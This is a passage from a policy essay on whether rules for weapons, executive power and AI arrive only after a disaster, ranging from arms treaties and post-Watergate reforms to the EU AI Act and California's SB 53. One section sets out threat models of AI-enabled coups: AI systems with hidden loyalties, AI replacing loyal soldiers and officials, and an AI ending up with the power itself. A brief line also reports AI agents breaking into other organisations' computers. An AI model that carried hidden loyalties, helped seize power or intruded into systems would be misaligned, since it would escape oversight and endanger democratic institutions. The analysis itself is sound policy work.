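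The convention did not restrain the great power that wanted the weapons most, and the United States had already decided to stop before it signed. The effect on other countries is harder to judge. No government now openly claims a right to germ weapons, and those that have pursued them, such as Iraq and South Africa, had to do so in secret, which makes it harder to train soldiers to use them or to threaten anyone with them. But rulers who plan to use a forbidden capability at home may not mind keeping it secret until they use it.

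### A verification protocol and an anthrax attack

Governments spent much of the 1990s trying to repair the convention. From 1995 a negotiating group worked on a protocol that would have required members to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept occasional visits to them, and submit to an investigation if another member accused them of a violation. A new international organisation would have run the system. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a complete text of about 200 pages.

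The Bush administration rejected the draft verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention on 25 July 2001. Its envoy said that the protocol would not detect cheating and would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The objection about detection was serious, because a fermenter that makes vaccine one week can make a weapon the next, and its operators can clean it before inspectors arrive. Supporters replied that even imperfect inspections would make cheating slower and riskier. Several other governments also disliked parts of the text and were probably content to let the United States take the blame.

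The 2001 anthrax attacks are some of the clearest evidence against relying on a shock. Starting that September, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators. Five people died and another 17 fell ill. The public was terrified, and negotiators already had a nearly finished protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that addressed this danger. Yet in December, on the last day of the convention's review conference, the American delegation proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year. Congress passed domestic controls on dangerous germs and spent heavily on biodefence. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, one of the places the administration had wanted to shield from visitors.

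The attacks may even have hardened the administration's position, since they made biodefence more important and therefore more secret. Chemical weapons, by contrast, are covered by a treaty with inspectors, an agency and deadlines for destroying stocks. Governments signed it in 1993, after Iraq had gassed Iranian soldiers and Kurdish villagers through much of the 1980s. But the gassing was not the only difference between the two cases, because the chemical industry had helped to design the inspections and the Cold War had just ended.

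### Blinding lasers

The blinding laser protocol of 1995 is a clearer example of acting early. By the 1980s armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and engineers could see that a similar beam would destroy a soldier's retina from far away. Sweden and Switzerland raised the problem at a Red Cross conference in 1986. Between 1989 and 1991 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held meetings of eye doctors, psychiatrists, lawyers and weapons specialists, and published their findings. The experts stressed that such wounds were permanent and that surgeons could do almost nothing to repair them.

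At first the United States opposed a ban. Its lawyers asked why it should be lawful to kill a soldier but not to blind one, and its officers worried that a treaty would cast suspicion on every rangefinder. In 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of American laser programmes, including a rifle-mounted device meant to disable enemy sights that could also blind anyone looking through them. By then a Chinese state company was advertising a portable laser at arms fairs as a weapon that could damage eyes. On 1 September the US defense secretary, William Perry, renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently, and that autumn the Army cancelled the rifle device. Governments adopted the protocol in Vienna on 13 October.

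The rule is narrow. Members may develop and own lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or to someone wearing glasses, but they may not use them or transfer them to anyone. It is lawful to dazzle people temporarily, to aim a laser at a camera or a tank's sights, or to blind someone by accident while using a laser to measure a distance. The rule defines blindness as vision worse than 20/200 on an eye chart with both eyes open.

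Armies accepted the ban because those exceptions let them keep every laser they were already using, and few officers had asked for the one they gave up. They could also imagine their own soldiers being blinded, because a cheap hand-held weapon would soon have reached guerrillas and smaller armies. The ban did stop some programmes, though the weapons developers who wanted them had little support higher up. No army is known to have used such weapons on a large scale since. As of this May, 111 countries had joined the protocol, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

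The same conference in Vienna was also supposed to tighten the rules on landmines, which were then killing or maiming thousands of people every year, most of them civilians. The delegates could not agree on how to do so, although they had banned a weapon with almost no victims under the same consensus rule in the same three weeks. Nearly every army stocked mines and had plans that relied on them. This suggests that whether powerful users already depend on something matters more than how much harm it has done, which is an argument for acting early. Canada and other frustrated governments later negotiated a landmine ban outside that forum, and signed it in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China.

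### Autonomous weapons

The protocol on blinding lasers belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members add a protocol for each kind of weapon. Since 2014 they have also been discussing autonomous weapons, which pick out and attack targets without a person intervening. An autonomous drone can fly to an area, recognise something as a tank or a soldier, and strike it after its operator has lost contact.

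In 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a treaty by 2026 that would ban autonomous weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with the laws of war, and regulate all other autonomous weapons. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), conceded this March that governments would realistically miss the deadline, according to ThePrint. The pace had not been urgent, and the convention's 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

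The expert group adopted a text by consensus on 4 September 2026. In it, the group asks governments to keep autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command, to limit their targets and the time and area in which they operate, and to be able to switch them off where feasible. The text also states that nobody can transfer responsibility for an attack to a machine. But the group could not agree on what to forbid, and the text omits two bans the ICRC wanted, one on autonomous weapons that target people and one on those whose behaviour nobody can predict. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the references to human control set no new legal standard and do not require constant human control of a weapon.

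Many countries supported going further. By August, more than 70 had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the CCW to start negotiations. The five opponents were the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The United States had voted for the Assembly's first resolution on these weapons in 2023.

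When the CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, the delegates had several plans to consider. The last row of the table shows what they adopted.

| | What the expert group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
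| Elmer Schialer of Peru, a committee chair | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision of the conference | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The United States argued that governments can revise a non-binding document as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomy in weapons, used well, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The first point has some force, since the Montreal Protocol needed special procedures to keep up with chemistry, but those procedures were themselves binding.

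Every decision needed the consent of all 128 members. Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and the conference never adopted an agenda. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the central sentence was weakened during the last night. A "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the group's task in the draft was still to "negotiate", and the text mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three the task was to "elaborate" an instrument and the mention of prohibitions was gone. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies' accounts match the outline. Around 100 countries had supported binding rules, according to Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’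 by 2028*.

The meeting ended before dawn on 21 November. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that one could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The optimistic view has some support. Until now the group's mandate was only to collect elements of a possible instrument. It must now write one and recommend in 2028 whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. But any single member can block that recommendation, and the governments that objected this year have given no sign of changing their minds.

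The strongest armies want autonomous weapons, but they did not want blinding lasers, and that mattered in Vienna. It is also largely too late to ban autonomous weapons before they are used. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that countries are already developing and using weapons that choose their own targets, though campaigners say that use is still limited to some cases in a few war zones. The wars in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East have raised alarm about these weapons but also shown armies how useful they are, and a shock of this kind can increase demand for a weapon faster than demand for a rule against it.

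### Going around the objectors

Some governments and former officers now want to negotiate elsewhere, as happened with landmines. A majority could then write a strong treaty that no objector could block. Japan gave the main argument against this in 2024, when it told the United Nations that rules would be effective only if the countries with the technology took part. As 日本時事新聞 points out, a treaty that Russia, China and North Korea stayed out of would bind Japan but not these neighbours.

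The landmine treaty offers some evidence for each side. More than 160 countries joined, most of the trade in mines stopped, and even some governments outside the treaty cut back. But in the past two years, after the ban had seemed settled for a generation, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left because they fear a Russian invasion and their soldiers again think they need mines. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated outside the consensus process would probably still be worth having, since willing governments could adopt the prohibitions that were removed to reach consensus, and objectors could join later. But it can't be relied on to restrain a country that fears an attack by its neighbour.

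Even a strong protocol within the CCW would miss much of the danger of a person using AI to take power. The convention covers armed conflict, and a 2001 amendment expressly excludes riots and other internal disturbances, which is how a government would probably describe protests against a coup. Under the September text, a responsible human would be in command, which is a sensible safeguard against a machine that attacks the wrong people but not against a commander who misuses it. Nothing governments have discussed in Geneva would require a weapon to be able to refuse an order to fire on protesters.

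## Limits on executive power adopted after abuse

The weapons treaties put few limits on the person who gives the orders. Where countries limit that person, they do so mostly through domestic law, with rules on when a president may start a war, read people's letters or dismiss an investigator. Such rules have usually followed an abuse of the power they limit. The United States adopted several within five years in the 1970s, and since 2025 President Trump has tested nearly all of those.

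### Watergate and the Church Committee

In June 1972 police arrested five men who had broken into the Democratic National Committee's offices in the Watergate building in Washington. The men were working for President Nixon's re-election campaign, and Nixon helped cover this up. Officials in his own government repeatedly resisted him. Johnnie Walters, the head of the tax service, received a list of Nixon's opponents to investigate and locked it in a safe. Mark Felt, a senior FBI official, passed information to the *Washington Post*. In October 1973 Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the special prosecutor on the case, and the attorney general and his deputy left office rather than obey. A third official carried out the order, but the public was so angry that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, who won a Supreme Court case to obtain tapes of Nixon's conversations. Nixon resigned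 in August 1974.

That December, the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on Americans at home, and the Senate set up an inquiry under Frank Church of Idaho. The Church Committee found that the CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters and that the National Security Agency (NSA) had obtained copies of millions of telegrams. The FBI had tried to break up civil rights and anti-war groups and sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself. Presidents of both parties since Franklin Roosevelt had used the agencies for political purposes.

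Much of this harm was decades old by the time Congress acted, so the shock came from its disclosure. The disclosure depended on leakers and, in the FBI's case, on burglars who stole files from a Pennsylvania office in 1971 and mailed them to newspapers.

### The War Powers Resolution

Senator Jacob Javits of New York proposed limits on presidential wars in 1970 in response to Vietnam, so Congress had a draft well before Watergate. Nixon vetoed the final version, the War Powers Resolution, in October 1973, four days after his attorney general resigned over the Watergate investigation. Congress overrode the veto on 7 November with only four votes to spare in the House, and those votes may well have come from members swayed by Watergate.

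The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025) explains that a president who sends forces into hostilities without a declaration of war must notify Congress within 48 hours. The president must end the fighting after 60 days unless Congress authorises it, but may take up to 30 more days to withdraw forces safely. Congress also gave itself the power to order forces out at any time by a concurrent resolution, which passes both chambers and does not go to the president.

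The Supreme Court undermined that last power in 1983. In *INS v. Chadha*, a case about immigration, it ruled that Congress cannot make a measure legally binding without presenting it to the president. Congress now needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to end a war if the president vetoes the measure. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) calls this an inversion of the Constitution, which requires a majority in Congress before a war can start.

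The 60-day clock runs without any vote, so presidents have disputed whether they are engaged in "hostilities", a word the law does not define. The Reagan administration treated at least ten months of clashes with Iran in 1987 and 1988 as separate incidents, each with its own clock. The Obama administration argued in 2011 that bombing Libya did not count as hostilities, partly because American forces were in little danger. The Trump administration made a similar argument in November 2025 about its strikes on boats that it said were carrying drugs.

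The war with Iran has been the law's hardest test. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026. On 1 May, as the 60 days ran out, Trump told Congress that hostilities had ended with a ceasefire on 7 April, though the US Navy was still blockading Iranian ports and had fired on and seized an Iranian ship. In June both chambers directed him to withdraw, the Senate by 50 votes to 48. This was the first time both had done so since the law passed, according to *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026). The White House answered that the resolution had no force of law. In September the Senate narrowly rejected another resolution (Mascaro, 2026, *Senate rejects resolution to halt the Iran war*), and an advocacy group asked a court to declare the war unconstitutional. The Democrats won both chambers in November, but Anderson (2026) points out in *Congress's Options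 for Ending the Iran War* that they will still be far short of the votes to override a veto.

Defenders of presidential power say the law was never valid. The Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* states that every president since 1973 has considered its central features unconstitutional. Just Security disputes this for the 60-day clock, because the Justice Department's own lawyers accepted in 1980 that Congress could set such a limit. The law has not stopped a president determined to continue a war, but it still forces presidents to report and lets opponents force votes. This probably makes some wars shorter or less likely, though nobody can count the wars that presidents decided against.

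### Surveillance law after 2001

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of October 1978 had a firmer design. Officials who want to wiretap someone in the United States for foreign intelligence must first persuade a special court that the target is probably a foreign power or its agent. An official who deliberately wiretaps without legal authority can go to prison for up to five years. Before the Act, the Supreme Court had ruled in 1972 that spying on domestic groups required a warrant, but had left open whether foreign intelligence surveillance did too, and President Ford's administration had backed a bill in 1976.

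In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept some Americans' international communications without approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Senior Justice Department officials won some changes in 2004 by threatening to resign, and the *New York Times* revealed the programme the next year. Prosecutors charged nobody for running it. In 2008 Congress legalised much of the programme and shielded the telephone companies that had helped with it from lawsuits. Section 702, added that year, lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants, under procedures the court approves once a year. The agencies inevitably also collect messages to and from Americans, which the FBI can search without a warrant.

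Congress kept one means of control over the programme by making Section 702 expire unless lawmakers vote to renew it. The renewal debates brought concessions, and the 2024 extension wrote the FBI's internal approval rules for searches into law. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites FBI figures showing that searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Much of that drop came before the 2024 law, so the prospect of losing the programme may have mattered as much as the law itself.

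Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June this year. Some Republicans had long demanded a warrant requirement. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Democratic support then collapsed when Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist and former mortgage official, as temporary head of the intelligence agencies. Collection continues because the court had approved another year of it in March. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reports that some members of Congress expect a legal challenge. The Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, considers the question settled because Yahoo refused to comply with an order during a similar gap in 2008 and lost. By early December, congressional leaders were discussing whether to put a renewal into the annual defence bill.

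Even so, Section 702's expiry date has given Congress more leverage over surveillance than it has over the war. A president who wants to keep Section 702 after March 2027 will probably need a majority in Congress, whereas opponents of the Iran war need two-thirds to stop it. Congress meant the 60-day clock to make the president win a majority for war too, but nobody could make Trump stop when the 60 days ran out.

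### Inspectors and special prosecutors

The Inspector General Act, also enacted in October 1978, placed an inspector general in each of twelve agencies to audit and investigate the agency and report to both its head and Congress. Its sponsors worried more about fraud and waste than about another president abusing power as Nixon had. A president could dismiss an inspector general but had to tell Congress why. Reagan dismissed them all when he took office in 1981 and later rehired some. Congress began requiring 30 days' notice in 2008 and detailed reasons in 2022.

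In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email without giving the notice or reasons required by a law that set almost no consequences for violations. That September, a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate them because he could give notice and dismiss them again.

The Ethics in Government Act, signed two weeks after the Inspector General Act, made senior officials disclose their finances and created an office to supervise ethics rules. It also responded to Nixon's 1973 order to fire the Watergate special prosecutor. Under the act, a panel of judges would appoint a special prosecutor, later called an independent counsel, to investigate top officials, and the attorney general could remove that person only for good cause. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 1988. Critics objected that a prosecutor with one target and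 no fixed budget has little reason to stop. Republicans came to agree during the investigation of the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran, and Democrats during Kenneth Starr's investigation of President Clinton.

Congress had given these provisions an expiry date, and it let them lapse in 1999, after both parties had suffered from them. The expiry date therefore ended a check on the government, unlike the one in Section 702, which applies to a government power. The disclosure rules remain, though Trump removed the head of the ethics office in February 2025.

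### The German Basic Law

All four American reforms were ordinary statutes, so a later Congress could weaken them by majority vote with the president's consent. West Germany adopted much stronger limits after Nazi rule.

Under the Weimar constitution of 1919, a two-thirds majority of parliament could change any part of the constitution. In March 1933, with the Communist deputies under arrest or in hiding and stormtroopers in the hall, parliament used this power to pass the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws alone. The 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, was designed to prevent a repeat. Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that would affect the principles of human dignity, democracy and the rule of law, or the division of the country into states that take part in making its laws. Experts who met at Herrenchiemsee in Bavaria in August 1948 had drafted an earlier version of this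 article.

The article has survived more than sixty amendments to the rest of the Basic Law. The Federal Constitutional Court, which opened in 1951, has never struck down an amendment under it. It came closest in 1970, when it upheld an amendment that let the government wiretap people without court review. Three of the eight judges thought the amendment violated the article. So even an unamendable principle depends on how judges read it. No government has yet tried to overthrow this one.

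*Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (Holmes, 1988) addresses the main objection to rules of this kind, which is that voters have no clear reason to obey a majority that died long ago or to let a minority block a change. The objection is weaker for rules that protect elections and free speech, because later majorities need both to govern at all. It is much stronger for rules about policy, and a detailed AI law would contain many of them.

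West Germans could write the Basic Law only because foreign armies had destroyed the Nazi regime. No parliament or court inside Germany had managed to remove Hitler. A government with decisively better AI than every other country might have no outside enemy able to remove it.

### Elster's paradox

In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, Elster (1995) found that assemblies in Europe and North America from the 1780s to the 1990s nearly always wrote constitutions after a crisis, such as a revolution, a lost war or the collapse of a regime. A constitution should last indefinitely, so it ought to be written calmly and with future generations in mind, but crises encourage passion and let those who command troops or crowds bargain by threat. In 1789, the French king moved soldiers close to Versailles, where the assembly was meeting, while the assembly relied on the crowds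 in Paris. In calm times, however, nobody feels any need to compromise, and people with unlimited time may never agree.

Elster's main exception is Sweden, which adopted a new constitution in 1974 without a crisis, after two commissions and almost twenty years of work. It removed the king's remaining political powers, which he had stopped using long ago, so it required about as little sacrifice as the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Elster also cited Poland after 1992 as a country that failed to finish a constitution because nothing forced it to. Poland finished one in 1997, two years after he wrote, which suggests that the absence of a crisis delays agreement more than it prevents it.

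Elster proposed that a special assembly write the constitution, because a legislature would favour its own powers. He also proposed that the assembly meet away from the capital, under a time limit, with no armed forces nearby. The constitution should take effect only after a delay, so that its drafters can't be sure who will benefit first. He admitted that countries in a crisis rarely have time to wait.

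### Emergencies that enlarge power

A crisis can also expand executive power. An arsonist burned the German parliament building on 27 February 1933, and the next day President Hindenburg used his emergency power under the Weimar constitution to sign the Reichstag Fire Decree. The decree suspended freedom of speech, the press and assembly, and let the police open letters, tap telephones and hold people without trial. It stayed in force until 1945. People who want more power can also use a policy window, and they may need only one signature rather than the approval of a legislature that limits on power usually require.

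In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argues that American government expands during a war or depression and then shrinks afterwards, but not to where it would otherwise have been. New agencies and laws survive, and people get used to them. He called this a ratchet. One of his examples is a 1917 law against trading with the enemy, which Franklin Roosevelt used in 1933 to close the country's banks in peacetime.

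The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that the ratchet is general, since American courts and legislatures have often restored civil liberties after wars and sometimes extended them. The reforms of the 1970s support their view, but one of them also shows how hard it can be to restore limits. In 1976 Congress limited national emergencies, several of which had outlived their causes by decades, and gave itself the power to end new ones by concurrent resolution. *Chadha* invalidated that power as well, and presidents have renewed an emergency over Iran every year since 1979.

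A government might respond to an AI disaster by taking control of the most capable models, with few limits on how it uses them. That could reduce the danger from rogue systems and terrorists but increase the danger from rulers.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will rule

Rivals sometimes accept limits when they do not know which of them will have to obey. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made this argument in 1962, and Buchanan later wrote of a "veil of uncertainty". People behind this veil know their own interests but not whether they will be in government or opposition when the rule applies.

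Suppose a party expects to hold power with probability *p*. Unchecked power would be worth *g* to it, and it would lose *l* if its rival had the same power. It should support a limit when

(1 − *p*) × *l* > *p* × *g*

If a party would lose twice as much under a rival's unchecked power as it would gain from holding that power itself, it benefits from a limit as long as its chance of holding power is below two-thirds. Two evenly matched parties would therefore both agree to the limit, but a party that expects to stay in office would refuse.

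The two-term limit on American presidents partly fits this pattern, since Roosevelt broke a custom, but no law, by winning four elections. Republicans won Congress in 1946 and, out of resentment of Roosevelt, proposed the amendment the next year. Every Republican who voted supported it. Because it exempted the sitting president, Harry Truman, nobody in Congress could know whom it would hurt, and the first president it stopped from running again was a Republican, Dwight Eisenhower. In a study of constitutions since the eighteenth century, Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg likewise found that countries were more likely to let courts strike down laws when elections were competitive, which suggests that parties want protection in case they lose.

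This kind of bargain can be made without a disaster, which makes it the most hopeful model for early limits on whoever controls powerful AI. But it depends on the parties being unsure who will hold power. The leading companies and governments can't yet be sure who will control the most capable systems in five years. Once one of them is confident of staying ahead, it has little reason to sign.

### Why AI may break the pattern

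On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The 1987 constitution, adopted after decades of military rule and mass protests, requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it. Staff barricaded the doors, and 190 members got in and voted unanimously to end martial law less than three hours after the declaration. The rule worked because enough soldiers were reluctant to stop the vote, and many moved slowly or avoided using force.

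Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies. They describe three dangers from systems that surpass the best human experts at things like strategy, weapons development and hacking. A head of state or company could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one leader instead of to the law. Someone could hide a loyalty in a system that other people trust, so that an army might deploy it without knowing whom it would obey. Or a few people could have sole use of the most capable systems and plan better than anyone else could.

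Every reform in this section came from people who still had power after the abuse. Congress could override Nixon's veto, and Allied armies could occupy Germany. After a successful AI-enabled coup, nobody would be able to pass a law to prevent another.

The best reply is that there would be warnings. About half of coup attempts have failed, and a failed attempt with AI might frighten legislators more than any hypothetical one could. South Korea's Assembly responded this way in July 2025, when it barred soldiers and police from entering its premises without the speaker's permission. Turkey's failed coup of 2016 had the opposite effect. President Erdoğan declared an emergency, dismissed more than 100,000 public employees and won a referendum that expanded the powers of his office. A failed coup against a government strengthens that government, so it helps checks on power only if the government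 wants them.

Smaller abuses might also come to light first. A president might use AI to read opponents' messages long before anyone could use it to replace an army, and a successful coup in one country could alert others. But the disclosures of the 1970s came from people, such as Felt, who saw something wrong and told someone. If AI systems do the work of such officials, there may be no one left to do this, though developers could build the systems to refuse unlawful orders or report them.

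One participant in an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* also points out that someone who seizes power through AI has to trust it completely and can't easily use humans to keep it in check, so the AI could end up with the power instead. That risk might make a careful plotter hesitate, so an attempt would be less likely, but it would not make a failed attempt more useful as a warning.

Whether we can expect a warning depends mostly on who first gets the ability to seize power with AI. If that ability spreads gradually, some overconfident general or executive with mediocre systems will probably try too early and fail in public. If only a few people have the best systems, they can wait until they are nearly certain to succeed, and the first attempt anyone sees may be the one that works.

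## AI laws passed without an AI disaster

Legislators have passed binding laws on powerful AI before any AI disaster. By the summer of 2026, the European Union, South Korea and California had such laws in force, and New York had passed one that takes effect in January 2027. These laws are the most direct evidence against the view that AI rules have to follow a catastrophe. But they require much less of developers than the rules people usually have in mind when they say a catastrophe must come first.

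### The EU AI Act before and after ChatGPT

Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation before she became president of the European Commission in 2019, and the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal was mostly a product-safety law that regulated uses of AI according to their risk. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and required good data, documentation and human oversight for "high-risk" ones such as hiring, marking exams and judging loan applications. It was unclear where a model that people could use for nearly anything would fit.

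OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had about 100 million users within two months. EU governments were already discussing general-purpose AI, but the position they adopted six days after the release mostly left the Commission to decide later how the high-risk rules would apply to such systems. In June 2023 the European Parliament called for direct duties on the companies that build the underlying models. In November France, Germany and Italy resisted these duties, partly to protect young European developers such as Mistral, and proposed codes of conduct instead. Negotiators agreed on binding duties in December, and the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

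Without ChatGPT, the EU would probably have passed an AI Act at about the same time, but with much vaguer rules for the most capable models. Like the elixir deaths of 1937, ChatGPT's release changed the contents of a bill that was already before the legislature.

The EU AI Act requires every company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It adds duties for models with "systemic risk". Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that the law presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and that the Commission can add others. Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's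 *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers developers must address, including biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. A risk can qualify because its effects are "reasonably foreseeable", so nobody has to prove that a model has already hurt someone. The 1977 American law that let regulators restrict CFCs took the same approach.

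Article 101 of the Act lets the Commission fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose fines for breaking the rules, and also for withholding information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a measure the Commission has requested.

### Delays and the first enforcement

The duties for high-risk uses were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them in a package called the Digital Omnibus, mainly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila et al., 2025) describes the package as deregulation under geopolitical pressure, and both explanations are probably true. Parliament approved the change in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of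 the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). It took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Most high-risk systems now have until December 2027, and those built into regulated products such as medical devices have until August 2028.

The Omnibus did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, which negotiators added to the Act after ChatGPT. Those rules are in force, while the high-risk rules, which the Commission had prepared since 2021, are late. It helped that the general-purpose rules cover a few dozen companies and that a single office in Brussels enforces them. The high-risk rules need authorities in 27 countries. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March only eight countries had told the Commission which authority would be the contact point, although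 the deadline had passed the previous August.

Developers of general-purpose models had a year to adjust before the Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents some of the companies. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. That summer, AI agents had also broken into other organisations' computers. In response to these incidents, a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. It had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

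A request for information is the mildest of the office's powers, and the office is small. Agence Europe reports that 40 of its 140 staff work on safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*), and Stan (2026) counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). When Ojanen and colleagues asked European experts what would keep the Act effective as AI changes, money and staff for enforcement came first, well ahead of anything in the wording of the law.

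### California's two bills

California is the better test of what a legislature will accept before a disaster, because it tried twice. In 2024 Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, even though a small model used for something dangerous could be worse, and that this might give the public false confidence. He also wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

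That month Newsom asked three experts to recommend an approach. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out in June 2025. It endorsed no bill, but it argued that policymakers should use modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as harms already observed. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Companies would publish information about their models and safety practices, outsiders could test the models without fear of being sued, and the law would protect employees who report problems. The state would also collect reports of harm after models are released.

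Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, exactly a year after he had vetoed the first.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one before training, and follow it | Publish one, and follow it |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No rule |
| Ability to shut the model down fully | Required | No rule |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | No rule, but developers must disclose their use of outside evaluators |
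| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Employees who report dangers | Protected | Protected |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 kept SB 1047's rules about what developers must disclose but dropped nearly all its rules about what they may do. It also reduced the penalties. Under SB 1047, the first fine for a model that needed $100 million of computing could have reached $10 million. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for which a $1 million fine is a small expense. Still, the law makes a company's own safety promises enforceable, since the attorney general can sue a company that breaks them or makes misleading claims about catastrophic risk. It also requires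 large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally.

New York also weakened its RAISE Act before it became law. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators had agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. Large developers will have to publish and follow safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new state office will supervise them. The fines are now at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

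Both state laws could be overturned. President Trump opposes separate state rules for AI, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. Congress could also override them, though in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

### South Korea, the Council of Europe and China

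South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, after legislators had spent years merging earlier bills into it. The act took effect in January 2026. Companies must label AI-generated content and tell people when they are dealing with AI. Those that provide "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care and lending must manage the risks and keep a human in charge. Developers of models above a computing threshold must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The act only just counts as binding governance, because the maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government has said that it will not impose any fines for at least the first year.

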